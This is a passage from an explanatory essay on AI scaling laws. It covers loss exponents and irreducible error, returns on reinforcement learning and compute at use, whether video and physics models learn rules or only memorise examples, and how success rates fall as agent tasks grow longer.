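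Nobody has trained a model with a loss close enough to E to measure E directly, so researchers estimate it in the same fit as the exponents. Ferbach and colleagues fitted one set of runs several times, each time allowing a different maximum for E, and got exponents from 0.048 to 0.074. At the lowest exponent, halving the loss above E would take 1.9 million times the compute; at the highest, it would take 12,000 times. A curve with two power-law terms fitted better still. Its slower term had an exponent of 0.03, so halving that term would take ten billion times the compute. *Predict before you train* (2026), a study of models for particle physics, similarly reports that E could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.2 with almost no change in the quality of the fit.

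Predictions from small runs have sometimes worked very well. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's loss on the company's own code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. But *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that DeepMind's formula, fitted to small runs, became less accurate as the gap in compute between those runs and the larger ones widened. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) fitted DeepMind's data with a small neural network and got about half the squared error of the formula. The formula is a useful summary of past runs, but it isn't derived from a theorem, and a forecast for a model a million times larger depends heavily on the choice of curve.

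### Poor returns, striking progress

In *The Scaling Paradox*, the essay published by Forethought, Ord compares the compute these models took with what they could do. GPT-3 took about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much again. Each was strikingly better than the model before it, even though, with an exponent of 0.05, 70 times the compute lowers the loss by only 19%. Ord says that in any other area of life people would hope to see some improvement from 70 times the resources, and would normally take the need for such increases as proof that things were going badly.

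He also points out that the loss in one of DeepMind's charts falls more slowly than a power law predicts, so the resources needed grow even faster than a fixed power. A loss curve has this shape when part of the loss is irreducible, meaning that no amount of intelligence could remove it.

Ord explains the paradox by arguing that developers had a lot of room to spend more. They could multiply the compute in the largest experiments by thousands and stay within a large company's budget. The result could be worth the expense if it replaced more than half of human labour. He adds that revenue may grow much faster than the technical measures improve, so profits from one model could pay for the next. He fairly describes the scaling laws as evidence of "poor but predictable scaling".

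Altman's rule, that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources put into it, is another way of reading the same curves. Under Kaplan's law, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 11%. Starting from a loss of 3, four such increases lower it by 0.33, 0.29, 0.26 and 0.23. These drops are similar enough that a logarithm describes them nearly as well as a power law does. With DeepMind's corrected formula, each drop is a third smaller than the last, so Altman's rule works only if equal percentage cuts in the loss that scaling can still remove count as equal gains in intelligence.

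Peter Coveney and Sauro Succi (2025) are much more pessimistic. In *The wall confronting large language models*, they argue that the exponents are so small that raising the reliability of language models to scientific standards is intractable. With an exponent of 0.1, cutting the error tenfold takes ten billion times the resources. Estimating an average by random sampling, which scientists already consider slow, takes only a hundred times as many samples for the same improvement.

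This would be a wall if the errors in a model's answers shrank only as fast as its loss. But much of the loss comes from uncertainty about wording. A model may give "The" and "It" similar probabilities as the first word of a reply, even when the number the reply will contain is certain. A model can also pass a calculation to an ordinary program. Coveney and Succi's argument is stronger where a model must estimate something directly from data and can't check the result.

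### What a small drop in loss can buy

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay about GPT-3, Gwern argues that small improvements in prediction matter. Suppose a model continuing a sentence about a woman called Janelle guesses at random between "he" and "she". A model that understands pronouns saves one bit, the information in a coin toss. Averaged over the 73 characters of Gwern's example, the saving is less than 0.02 bits per character, but any reader would notice the wrong pronoun.

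A model learns the easy things first, and they reduce the loss the most. Before training, it needs 8 bits to specify each character of text. Learning which letters are common lowers this to about 5, and learning to spell lowers it further. Keeping track of whether someone in a story is alive hardly changes the average, because the question rarely comes up. Gwern puts human performance at around 0.7 bits per character and argues that most of what we call intelligence lies in the last few tenths of a bit above that.

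He also wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, but he compared a figure in bits with one in natural logarithms. In the same unit, his numbers are about 2.30 and 1.73, a fall of only 25%. The smaller fall helps his argument, because GPT-3 could pick up many new tasks from a few examples in its instructions, much better than GPT-2 could.

Chinchilla shows even more clearly that a small drop in loss can accompany a larger gain in usefulness. DeepMind trained it with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, but made it a quarter of the size and used over four times as much text. The corrected formula gives losses of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. On MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. The models differed in a few other ways, so the loss may not explain the whole gain.

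Smooth progress can produce large gains in a model's pass rate on a test. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) follows OpenAI in fitting a power law to minus the logarithm of the pass rate. Halving that quantity replaces the pass rate with its square root, so successive halvings raise a pass rate of 1% to 10%, 32%, 56% and 75%. If the power law has no irreducible term, each halving requires multiplying the compute by the same factor. The step from 1% to 10% might not interest anyone, but the next two make the model useful enough to be a product.

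Lowering the remaining loss won't necessarily give a model valuable skills, because some of that loss must come from failing to predict details such as street addresses and the habits of individual writers. Gwern wrote that he didn't know what a further 30% fall in loss would add to GPT-3, and didn't know of anyone who did. A scaling law for loss doesn't predict which skills a model will gain, so developers have to test each skill separately.

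### Where the exponents come from

One explanation is the curse of dimensionality. Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan assume that the data lie near a surface with d dimensions, like the pictures of the two-jointed robot arm, where d is 2. A network with N parameters can divide that surface into roughly N patches, each about N^(−1/d) across. If it makes a straight-line approximation within each patch, its error is proportional to the square of the patch's width, or N^(−2/d). For small errors, the loss above E is proportional to the square of the error, so it falls as N^(−4/d). This gives

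α ≈ 4/d

Halving the loss above E therefore takes 2^(d/4) times as many parameters. That is 8 times as many for 12 dimensions, about a thousand times for 40, and 34 million times for 100. The number of parameters needed grows exponentially with d, as learning theory predicts for a function with no structure beyond smoothness.

But d depends on the kind of data, not its raw size. Ten times as many pictures of the robot arm, or ten times as many pixels in each, still depend on two joint angles. As long as d stays the same, the parameters needed grow only as a fixed power of the accuracy, though that power may be large. For this theory to imply exponential growth on the way to general AI, the data would have to keep gaining dimensions as the tasks got harder, and we can't learn whether it does from a scaling law measured on one dataset.

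Sharma and Kaplan confirmed the relation in experiments where they controlled d by training small networks to imitate other networks. Yasaman Bahri and colleagues extended the theory to the amount of data, and added that the exponent should be 1, whatever the dimension, when the only source of error is random noise in a finite sample. The theory is harder to test on text, where DeepMind's corrected α of 0.35 implies about 12 dimensions and Kaplan's 0.076 implies 53. Barkeshli and colleagues doubt that the explanation applies to text, which is a sequence of separate tokens and doesn't obviously lie on a smooth surface.

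Eric Michaud and colleagues suppose instead that a model learns separate skills in order of how often they are useful, and that the skill ranked k has a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+a). After the model has learned the n most common skills, the total frequency of the rest is proportional to 1/n^a. If each skill takes the same number of parameters, α equals a. Rarer skills take more text to learn, because their examples appear less often, and this makes β equal to a/(1 + a). With α = 0.34, the predicted β is 0.25, fairly close to DeepMind's original 0.28 but much further from the corrected value of 0.37.

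A 2025 theory by Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore is based on superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Two random directions in a space of m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so if the overlaps cause most of the loss, doubling the network's width, m, halves the loss. Developers usually make networks deeper as they make them wider, so the parameter count grows roughly as m³. This gives an α of about one third, close to both of DeepMind's values. On this account, the exponent depends mainly on the network's geometry and hardly at all on the data.

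Barkeshli and colleagues found evidence that the data matter too. They trained small neural networks to predict random walks among about 8,000 points joined by 53,000 random links. Neither the links nor the walks followed a power law, but the loss did, with an exponent of about 1 for parameters. The exponent was also about 1 for artificial text in which each token depended only on the one before, and about 0.5 for text written by small language models. So a power law in the loss doesn't require one in the data, and data with richer structure seem to give smaller exponents. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), a paper on the kind of loss used here, describes the cause as still unclear, and the conflicting theories support that view.

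### Reinforcement learning and compute at use

Scaling laws for loss cover only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training program strengthens whatever led to correct answers. They can also let the finished model work longer on each problem.

OpenAI's charts for o1 showed straight lines for both compute at use and compute for reinforcement learning, but with different slopes. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord estimated from charts of this kind that raising accuracy from 20% to 80% takes about 100 times as much compute at use, or about 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning. He also estimated that matching the gain from one GPT generation to the next would take around a million times as much reinforcement learning. These estimates are rough and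 rely on a few published charts, but they suggest companies got quick gains from reinforcement learning partly because they started with so little of it.

Part of the reason is that the model gets little information from each attempt. When it trains on text, every token provides feedback. In reinforcement learning, it may generate thousands of tokens and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right. That feedback carries at most one bit of information, and averages about 0.08 bits if the model succeeds only 1% of the time. As in the parity problem, a learner that gets no credit for being partly right has little information about how to improve.

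The straight lines must also bend. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 hours of graphics-chip time and found that S-shaped curves fitted their results. Accuracy rises slowly at first, then almost in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and finally levels off below some ceiling. Some changes to the training method only made the model reach its ceiling sooner, but others raised the ceiling. A straight line on a published chart may be the middle of such a curve, in which case it is little help in predicting how far the gains will go.

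The compute needed to use a model depends a lot on whether the system can check its work. Suppose an answer requires ten correct choices in a row, and the model gets each right half the time. If it can check only the finished answer, it needs 1,024 attempts on average, and each extra choice doubles that. Checking each choice as it goes reduces this to about 20 tries at single choices, and each extra choice adds two. So for the same model and problem, compute can grow exponentially or only linearly with the number of choices.

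In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues let models attempt the same problem many times. One model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software bugs with a single attempt at each, and 56% with 250 attempts, counting a bug as fixed if any attempt succeeded. Programmers can often find the successful attempt by running automatic tests, but there are no such tests for business plans.

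A company also has to pay for compute at use with every answer. It pays for training once and can spread that cost over billions of answers, but a hundred times more compute at use makes each answer cost about a hundred times as much. That could be well worth paying for a new drug but far too much for a restaurant recommendation.

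## Do larger models learn how the world works, or only more examples of it?

A scaling law describes how fast a model's errors shrink, but not why. They could shrink because the model has learned a rule or because it has stored more cases. Storing cases takes far more resources once things can be combined.

Suppose that objects have ten properties, such as weight, shape and slipperiness, and that each property has ten possible values. That makes 10 billion kinds of object. A model that stores each kind separately needs at least one example of each, which would take 317 years to collect at one per second. A model that learns what each value does, and can recombine these effects, needs to learn only 100 values. An eleventh property would multiply the number of examples the first model needs by ten, but would give the second only ten more values to learn.

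Real properties interact, so 100 is too low. A heavy object may be easy to hold unless it is also slippery. If the properties interact only in pairs, there are 45 pairs with 100 combinations each, or 4,500 things to learn. The number reaches 10 billion only if all ten properties have to be considered together, as in the parity problem.

### Bouncing balls

*How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue et al., 2024) trained video generators on simulated scenes simple enough to check exactly. In one, a ball crosses the screen at a constant speed. The model sees three frames, enough to work out the speed, and has to generate the rest.

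A model with 310 million parameters, trained on 3 million videos, had an average speed error of 0.012 for balls like those in its training videos. It could hardly have done better, because the measuring software had an error of 0.010 even on perfect videos. For balls with sizes or speeds outside the training range, the model's error was 0.427, about 35 times as large. More training data didn't reliably reduce this error. A smaller model's error on such balls was 0.433 after 30,000 videos, 0.328 after 300,000 and 0.358 after 3 million.

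A model trained only on videos of fast balls tended to speed up slow ones. When the researchers added mirror-image videos, a slow ball sometimes reversed direction with no physical cause, apparently because a mirrored video was the closest match in the training data. In another test, they trained a model on balls of one colour and squares of another, then swapped the colours. In all 1,400 trials, the model changed the object's shape to match its colour.

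Kang and colleagues conclude that the models imitate the nearest training example instead of learning the physical law. The evidence fits, but the test was harsh. The models were trained only on fast balls, and that data doesn't rule out a world where slow balls behave differently. They did better when the missing cases lay between ones in the training data. After training on collisions that left out a middle range of speeds, they predicted the missing collisions about as well as the rest.

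The researchers also tested recombination. Each scene contained a red ball and four objects that fell and hit one another. The four objects came from a list of eight types, including jars, bars and sticks, which allows 70 groups of four. The researchers trained a 456-million-parameter model on some of these groups, and people judged whether its videos looked physically plausible.

| Groups in training | Training videos | Implausible videos, familiar groups | Implausible videos, new groups |
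|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |

A model a fifth of the size, trained on 60 groups, failed on 24% of the new ones. Recombination therefore improved with more parameters and with more data. But the more varied training sets also contained more videos, so the table can't show how much variety and the number of videos each contributed.

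The six groups in the top row already included every pair of object types. A model that had learned how each pair interacts would have had nearly everything it needed, but this one still failed two times out of three. Its failure rate fell below 20% only when it was trained on 30 of the 70 groups. Whether there would be enough data for richer scenes depends on whether the examples needed grow with the number of groups or the number of pairs. With 80 types of object and ten in each scene, there would be 1.6 trillion groups but only 3,160 pairs. A model that had to see a large share of the groups would soon run out of data, while one that needed several examples of each pair would not. We can't tell which is more realistic from an experiment with eight types of object.

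### Goldfish and rarer things

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts, from goldfish to brushing teeth, appeared in five collections of captioned images from the web. They then tested 34 models that either match pictures with captions or draw pictures from descriptions. Each tenfold increase in the number of examples of a concept brought roughly the same gain in performance on it. For example, if going from 100 to 1,000 pictures adds ten percentage points, the next ten points take another 9,000 pictures and the ten after that take another 90,000.

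The pattern might arise because the models had seen near-copies of the test pictures, which are more likely to exist for common concepts. To check this, the researchers removed the 50 million pictures most similar to the test pictures from a collection of 200 million. The pattern remained in a model trained on the rest.

Here, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with percentage points of accuracy on a single concept. This isn't a direct measure of how it grows with the number of properties an object has. But most concepts are rare, and the different web collections tended to lack the same ones, so collecting more of the web mostly adds pictures of common things. Developers can avoid collecting some of this extra data by deliberately looking for rare concepts. They could avoid more of it if models recombined what they knew. For example, a person who has never seen an okapi can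 pick one out after hearing that it looks like a short giraffe with a zebra's legs.

### Games, roads and robot arms

A world model for a video game predicts the next picture from earlier pictures and the player's button presses. In *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024) trained such models on up to 8.6 years of recorded play from the multiplayer game *Bleeding Edge*. The loss followed a power law in compute, as it does for text. When they trained an 894-million-parameter model with ten times the compute used to fit that law, its loss closely matched their prediction.

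The best way to use extra compute depended on how many tokens represented each picture. With 256 tokens, the best use of ten times the compute was to train a model with about three times as many parameters on three times as much data. With 540 tokens, it was to use four times as many parameters and a little over twice the data. The researchers found similar curves in 14 days of recordings of people operating a robot arm.

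Driving seems to work the same way. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), from the driverless-taxi company Waymo, reported a power law based on 500,000 hours of driving. Larger models also did better in simulations where their own decisions affected what happened next.

These curves are good evidence that developers can predict the returns on a bigger model, but poor evidence on whether it learns rules, because a model that learns separate cases in order of how common they are can also produce a power law. Pearce and colleagues measured loss on the same game they trained on. A test on a map the model had never seen would be more informative.

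In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Fanqi Lin, Yingdong Hu and colleagues collected more than 40,000 demonstrations of tasks such as pouring water, then tested a robot in new rooms with new objects. Performance improved roughly as a power law in the number of different rooms and objects in the training data. Beyond a certain point, more demonstrations in the same room with the same object hardly helped. For two tasks, four people collected enough data in one afternoon for the robot to succeed about 90% of the time in new surroundings. The tasks were narrow, but the robot didn't need an example of every combination of room and object.

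### Kepler or Newton?

Good predictions don't show that a model has found the law behind them. Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses and could predict their positions very well. Newton's law of gravity explained the ellipses, and it also applied to tides and cannonballs.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network that predicts orbits learns the physics behind them. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and used a program to find the formula that best described its answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. In three of the formulas, the force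 didn't depend on distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law every time.

They found something similar with the board game Othello. Models trained on lists of moves nearly always predicted legal ones. But when the researchers further trained one to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places but still got the set of legal next moves exactly right. It had learned only as much about the board as its training required. That is an efficient way to predict moves, but it leaves the model badly prepared for other questions, such as who has more pieces. A developer would have to pay for more training for each one.

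In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure with orbits to the network's design. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn from data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Even after 20 billion tokens its map of space was imprecise, and without accurate distances it couldn't compute gravity. In small experiments on simple waves, when the number of bins doubled, a network needed about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map, so the data needed grows polynomially with the number of bins. Giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers removed the need for this data.

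After this change, small errors built up until planets fell into the sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to cope with slightly wrong inputs. Its predictions were then better than those of the version with bins, but it still hadn't learned Newton's law. Given 100 past positions, it fitted an ellipse, as Kepler had.

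They then let it see only two positions. For a short time step Δt, the next position of a planet is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where r is position and a is acceleration. The first two terms give the point the planet would reach by continuing in a straight line at the same speed, and gravity provides the last. Two positions aren't enough to determine the ellipse, so the network has to work out the acceleration. The researchers could now read the gravitational force from the network's internal activity almost exactly.

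This success is easy to overstate, because somebody who didn't already know Newton's law wouldn't know to show the network exactly two positions. The version that fitted ellipses also made better long-range predictions because it was less sensitive to noise, so training for accuracy alone would have favoured Kepler's ellipses. A network can also represent the force without using it for anything new, which Vafa's test was designed to detect. But a preference for the recent past is a very general assumption that holds across much of physics, and the network didn't need to be larger to benefit from it.

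### The cup on the laptop

Video models have improved a great deal since Kang's experiments. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) reports that Google's Veo 3 generated a video of a basketball bouncing downstairs in which the ball obeys gravity and deforms as it hits each step. But such videos are hard to interpret. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that a generated apple may fall because the model has captured the physics of the scene, or because the prompt mentioned a falling apple.

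Newer tests cover situations the models are less likely to have seen. In an example from *VGI-Bench* (2026), a laptop tilts but the cup on its lid stays where it is. In another, cars that should stay on tracks of their own colour leave them and drive through walls. The models also often lose track of which object is which, or where each one was a moment ago.

*Apple-π* (2026) compares scenes governed by one physical law with scenes where several apply in turn. The models generally did worse when laws combined, because they had to use the position and speed produced by one law as the starting point for the next. They also did worse on real scenes than on simulated ones, although the laws were the same. Both results suggest that large models still have the recombination problem that Kang's team found in small ones.

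Interactive models have the added difficulty of responding to whatever the user does. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates a scene that a user can move around in and keeps it consistent for a few minutes. DeepMind acknowledged that the range of actions was limited and that interactions between several characters were still hard to simulate. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, calls it an open question whether a system can learn how an environment works by watching video or has to act in it.

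### Build the structure in, or wait for it?

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models are being trained on the wrong kind of data. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy reported that he called them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. In lectures he compares a large language model, trained on roughly 10¹⁴ bytes of text, with a four-year-old child who has been awake for 16,000 hours. At about two million bytes a second, the child's eyes have delivered a similar amount. The text would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read, so the child learns very different things from about as much data. The comparison is rough because much of the visual data repeats from one moment to the next.

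LeCun doesn't want models to predict every pixel either. *A Survey* (2025), a review of robot learning, explains that his alternative, V-JEPA, hides part of a video and predicts an abstract description of what is missing. Such a model can learn that a branch will sway without having to guess the position of each leaf. His best evidence is V-JEPA 2, which Meta trained on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan how to pick up and move objects in laboratories that weren't in its training data. It needed very little robot data, but moving objects around a table is a modest task.

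Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, argues in her essay *From Words to Worlds* (2025) that AI needs "spatial intelligence". She writes that leading models rarely do better than chance at estimating distances and sizes or mentally rotating objects, and that generated videos often lose coherence within seconds. Her company, World Labs, builds models that generate three-dimensional scenes, so that objects out of view are still there when the viewer turns round. Li and LeCun both argue that text and ordinary video models are an inefficient way to model the world, but neither claims that the task is exponentially hard.

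The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum (2026) argues in *Language Is Not All You Need* that even mice are born with the means to model their surroundings, and that AI should have something similar built in. He suggests probabilistic programs, which are short pieces of code that describe how a situation works and which parts of it are uncertain.

His clearest evidence concerns towers of toy blocks. A program reconstructs the tower in three dimensions from a picture, then runs an approximate physics simulation several times with slightly different starting positions. It estimates the risk of collapse as the share of runs in which the tower falls. These estimates closely match people's judgments, and the program needs no training on falling towers. The same simulator can predict whether bumping a table will knock off more red blocks or more yellow ones. By contrast, a study published in January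 2025 found that leading models with vision struggled to match people's judgments of whether a stack of blocks was stable, though models have changed a lot since then.

Tenenbaum thinks people keep the number of combinations manageable by building a small model of each situation that includes only what matters. In his team's prototype, a language model suggests the relevant variables and writes the model as a program. When people told the prototype that a canoeist had a stomach virus, it added illness to its model of the race, and its judgments were closer to people's than those of a language model reasoning in words alone.

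He admits that human scientists have written at least part of the code in each domain where the approach works well. The block-tower program didn't have to learn physics from data because somebody supplied a physics engine. That works well for stacking blocks, but nobody has a comparable engine for social situations such as office politics. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) describes a compromise in which developers train video models with physical laws built in or combine them with a simulator.

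Other researchers expect the rules to emerge from scale and varied data. *Video as the New Language for Real-World Decision Making* (2024) argues that video generation could do for the physical world what language modelling has done for the digital one. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) makes a similar case for Veo 3, which can solve simple mazes by generating a video of the solution. It solved 78% of small mazes within ten attempts, compared with 14% for the previous version. Kang's recombination results and the robot demonstrations from many rooms also support this view. But better performance across varied situations doesn't show how much variety the next improvement will need.

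### Games without instructions

The ARC-AGI tests come closer to measuring whether a model can learn a rule it hasn't seen before. In ARC-AGI-2, a few examples show one pattern of coloured cells turning into another, and the solver must find the rule and apply it to a new pattern. Leading models scored in single digits when the test came out in March 2025. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6%.

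ARC-AGI-3 uses small video games that come without instructions. Players have to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and they score higher if they use fewer actions. People can solve all of the games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, the best model scored 0.5% when the test launched in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

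Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day. The difference came from the harness, the software around a model that controls what information it receives and retains at each step. ARC Prize uses the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other models, because that score came from its standard harness, which is the same for every company. The 99.9% run used features OpenAI designed to manage what information stays available to the model during a long game. OpenAI said Astra "saturates" the test, while The Next Web objected in a headline that the number came from "a harness, not the model". ARC Prize said it wasn't claiming Astra is general AI.

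The standard score is the fairer comparison between models, but the higher one is relevant to what a complete system can do. The gap suggests that Astra mainly struggled to keep track of what it had discovered, since the same model did almost perfectly with better help managing that information.

A system that could only retrieve stored cases would do badly on games it had never seen, so these scores are strong evidence that current models can recombine what they know, a skill that also improved with scale in Kang's video models. But designers build the games from familiar ideas such as objects and counting, and developers can train on the public games and others like them. High scores therefore don't show that a model could discover a new physical law, or apply a familiar one outside the range of its training, where extra data and parameters didn't reliably help Kang's models.

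The games also leave out much of what makes the physical world difficult. They take place on a grid of coloured cells, where a wall is either there or not. In Kang's experiments, whether a ball could pass through a gap sometimes depended on a difference of about a pixel, and the models produced convincing videos with the wrong outcome. More reasoning can't recover a measurement that isn't in the picture. A robot can move closer or push the ball to find out, but it then has to learn from real attempts, which are much slower than moves in a game.

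## How does the cost grow as tasks get longer?

A household robot or a program that repairs software has to get many steps right in a row. If each step succeeds with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, the probability of completing T steps is pᵀ. At 99% per step, a system completes ten steps 90% of the time, a hundred steps 37% of the time, and a thousand steps about once in 23,000 attempts. LeCun made this argument in 2023 on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model produces text one token at a time, each building on the ones before.)

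The success rate does fall exponentially with the length of the task, but that isn't the cost of doing longer tasks, because a better system makes fewer mistakes. Setting pᵀ to one half gives the length a system completes half the time:

T = ln 0.5 / ln p

If steps fail independently, a system has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps at 99% reliability per step, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Making a tenth as many errors therefore allows tasks about ten times as long, so the reduction in errors needed does not grow exponentially with length. If errors fall as a fixed power of compute, the compute needed grows as a fixed power of the length. That power could still be very large, and would be 20 with the exponent of 0.05 from Kaplan's scaling law.

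Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the formula to argue that progress can look slower than it is. To have a 50% chance of completing 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps, a model needs per-step accuracy of 50%, 71%, 84%, 92% or 96%, respectively. Each gain in accuracy is smaller than the last but still doubles the length of task the model can complete at that success rate.

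### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to fail and that the system never corrects its mistakes. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption by giving language models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn a model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so a failure must come from carrying out the steps.

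Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best, a version of Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs. If it had been 99% accurate on every turn, half its runs would have lasted 69 turns without a mistake. Larger models lasted longer, although the smaller ones could already do each step.

The researchers then edited the record of a model's earlier answers to make a chosen share of them wrong. The more wrong answers there were, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models coped better with a long record but not with one full of errors. A likely reason is that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue a series of mistakes with another mistake. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

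Reasoning also helped when the models received many words at once. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add four numbers without writing out its reasoning, but R1, the version trained to reason, could add over 100. GPT-5 added 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4, the next best, added 432. The formula implies that GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps. A model with tools could write a short program to do the sum, so the test measures the reliability of the model alone.

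If a system's error rate rises in proportion to the number of steps it has taken, the expected number of errors grows with the square of the task's length. Cutting the error rate tenfold then allows tasks only about 3.2 times as long with the same expected number of errors. Long tasks therefore require more resources, but the requirement still grows polynomially with length.

Correcting errors can let a system complete much longer tasks while repeating little work. Suppose a system makes errors in 1% of its steps, a check catches 90% of them, and the system redoes each step it finds wrong. About 0.1% of steps then stay wrong, so the task length it can complete half the time rises from 69 steps to 687. The system has to redo only about one step in a hundred, though it also has to run the checks.

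This works only if the check is reliable. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human oversight of AI systems, warns that asking a model to reconsider its answers can turn correct ones into wrong ones. If the check in the example also does this to 1% of the correct steps, the length drops to about 63, and the system would do better without the check. An automatic test of a computer program is usually a better check than asking the model to reconsider.

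### Does an agent have a half-life?

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, has measured how often AI agents complete software tasks that take people from seconds to many hours. An agent here is a language model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a way to run code. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a simple rule fitted the 2025 data about as well as METR's own curve. The rule is that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person.

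Each agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent that completes an hour's work half the time completes two hours' work a quarter of the time. Under this rule, an agent can do tasks only a third as long if it has to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, a seventieth as long for 99%, and about a seven-hundredth as long for 99.9%. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every seven months, they reach any given length with 99.9% success about five and a half years after they reach it with 50%. If it doubles every four months, the delay is about three years.

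People did better on long tasks than the rule predicts. They completed about half the tasks that took an hour and a half. Squaring the success rate each time the length doubles gives 0.4% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. (Ord's paper gives a prediction of 6.25% because it halves the rate at each doubling instead of squaring it.) People may have been better at recovering from mistakes.

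Others later fitted more flexible curves to the agents' results, and in 2026 Ord changed his mind, concluding that an agent's failure rate declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curves can't establish this. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half the tasks and 100 minutes on the other half. It completes about 25% of the 100-minute tasks and 12.5% of the 200-minute ones, where a single half-life would predict 6%. Nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier kind, so the failure rate seems to fall with length even though it is constant within every task.

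Repeating the same task gives a better test. With a constant failure rate, succeeding four times out of four is as hard as succeeding once at a task four times as long. The task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding all four times should therefore be a quarter of the length at which it has a 50% chance of succeeding once, and less than a quarter if the failure rate falls during a task. An analysis by Merlet Echavarría, cited by Zhao, found that it is shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4. Either the failure rate rises during a task, or the time a task takes people is a loose guide to how hard it is for an agent. We can't yet tell which from the data.

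METR's results for GPT-5 favour the second explanation. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Many of its failures were therefore not due to chance, and more careful execution or another attempt won't help with a step the agent never gets right.

### Searching for a plan

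An agent also has to decide which steps to take. With b choices at each of T steps, there are bᵀ possible plans, so checking all of them takes compute that grows exponentially with T. A Go player has around 250 legal moves on each turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences. In 1983 the computer scientist J. M. Robson proved that, under common rules, the time needed for perfect play grows exponentially as the board gets larger. Unlike the results about NP-hard problems, his proof doesn't rest on an unproved assumption.

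DeepMind's AlphaGo nevertheless beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. One of its neural networks suggested promising moves, and another estimated who was winning. Searching five moves ahead would mean examining about a trillion positions if the program considered every legal move, but only 243 if it considered three promising moves each time. The number of positions still grows exponentially with the number of moves ahead, but the estimate of who is winning lets the program stop searching long before the end of the game.

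AlphaGo Zero, its successor, examined only 1,600 continuations per move during training. It used much of its computation to learn what to look for, by playing 29 million games against itself. Search still helped, and DeepMind rated the network at 3,055 Elo points without it and 5,185 with it. Learned judgment can have gaps. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, another superhuman program, with an unusual strategy that a computer had found.

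Subgoals also reduce the search, by splitting a task into parts that can be planned separately. With ten choices at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible plans. If the agent can divide the task into four stretches of five steps and plan each one separately, it has to consider only 400,000. As long as the stretches stay the same length, the compute grows in proportion to how many there are. A traveller plans this way when she chooses a flight first and then a train to the airport. Subgoals help less when an early choice restricts all the later ones, as in packing a lorry.

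A Go program can also compute exactly what each move will do to the board. An agent in a kitchen or an office has to predict the results of its actions, and errors in those predictions can spoil a long plan.

### How accurate the world model has to be

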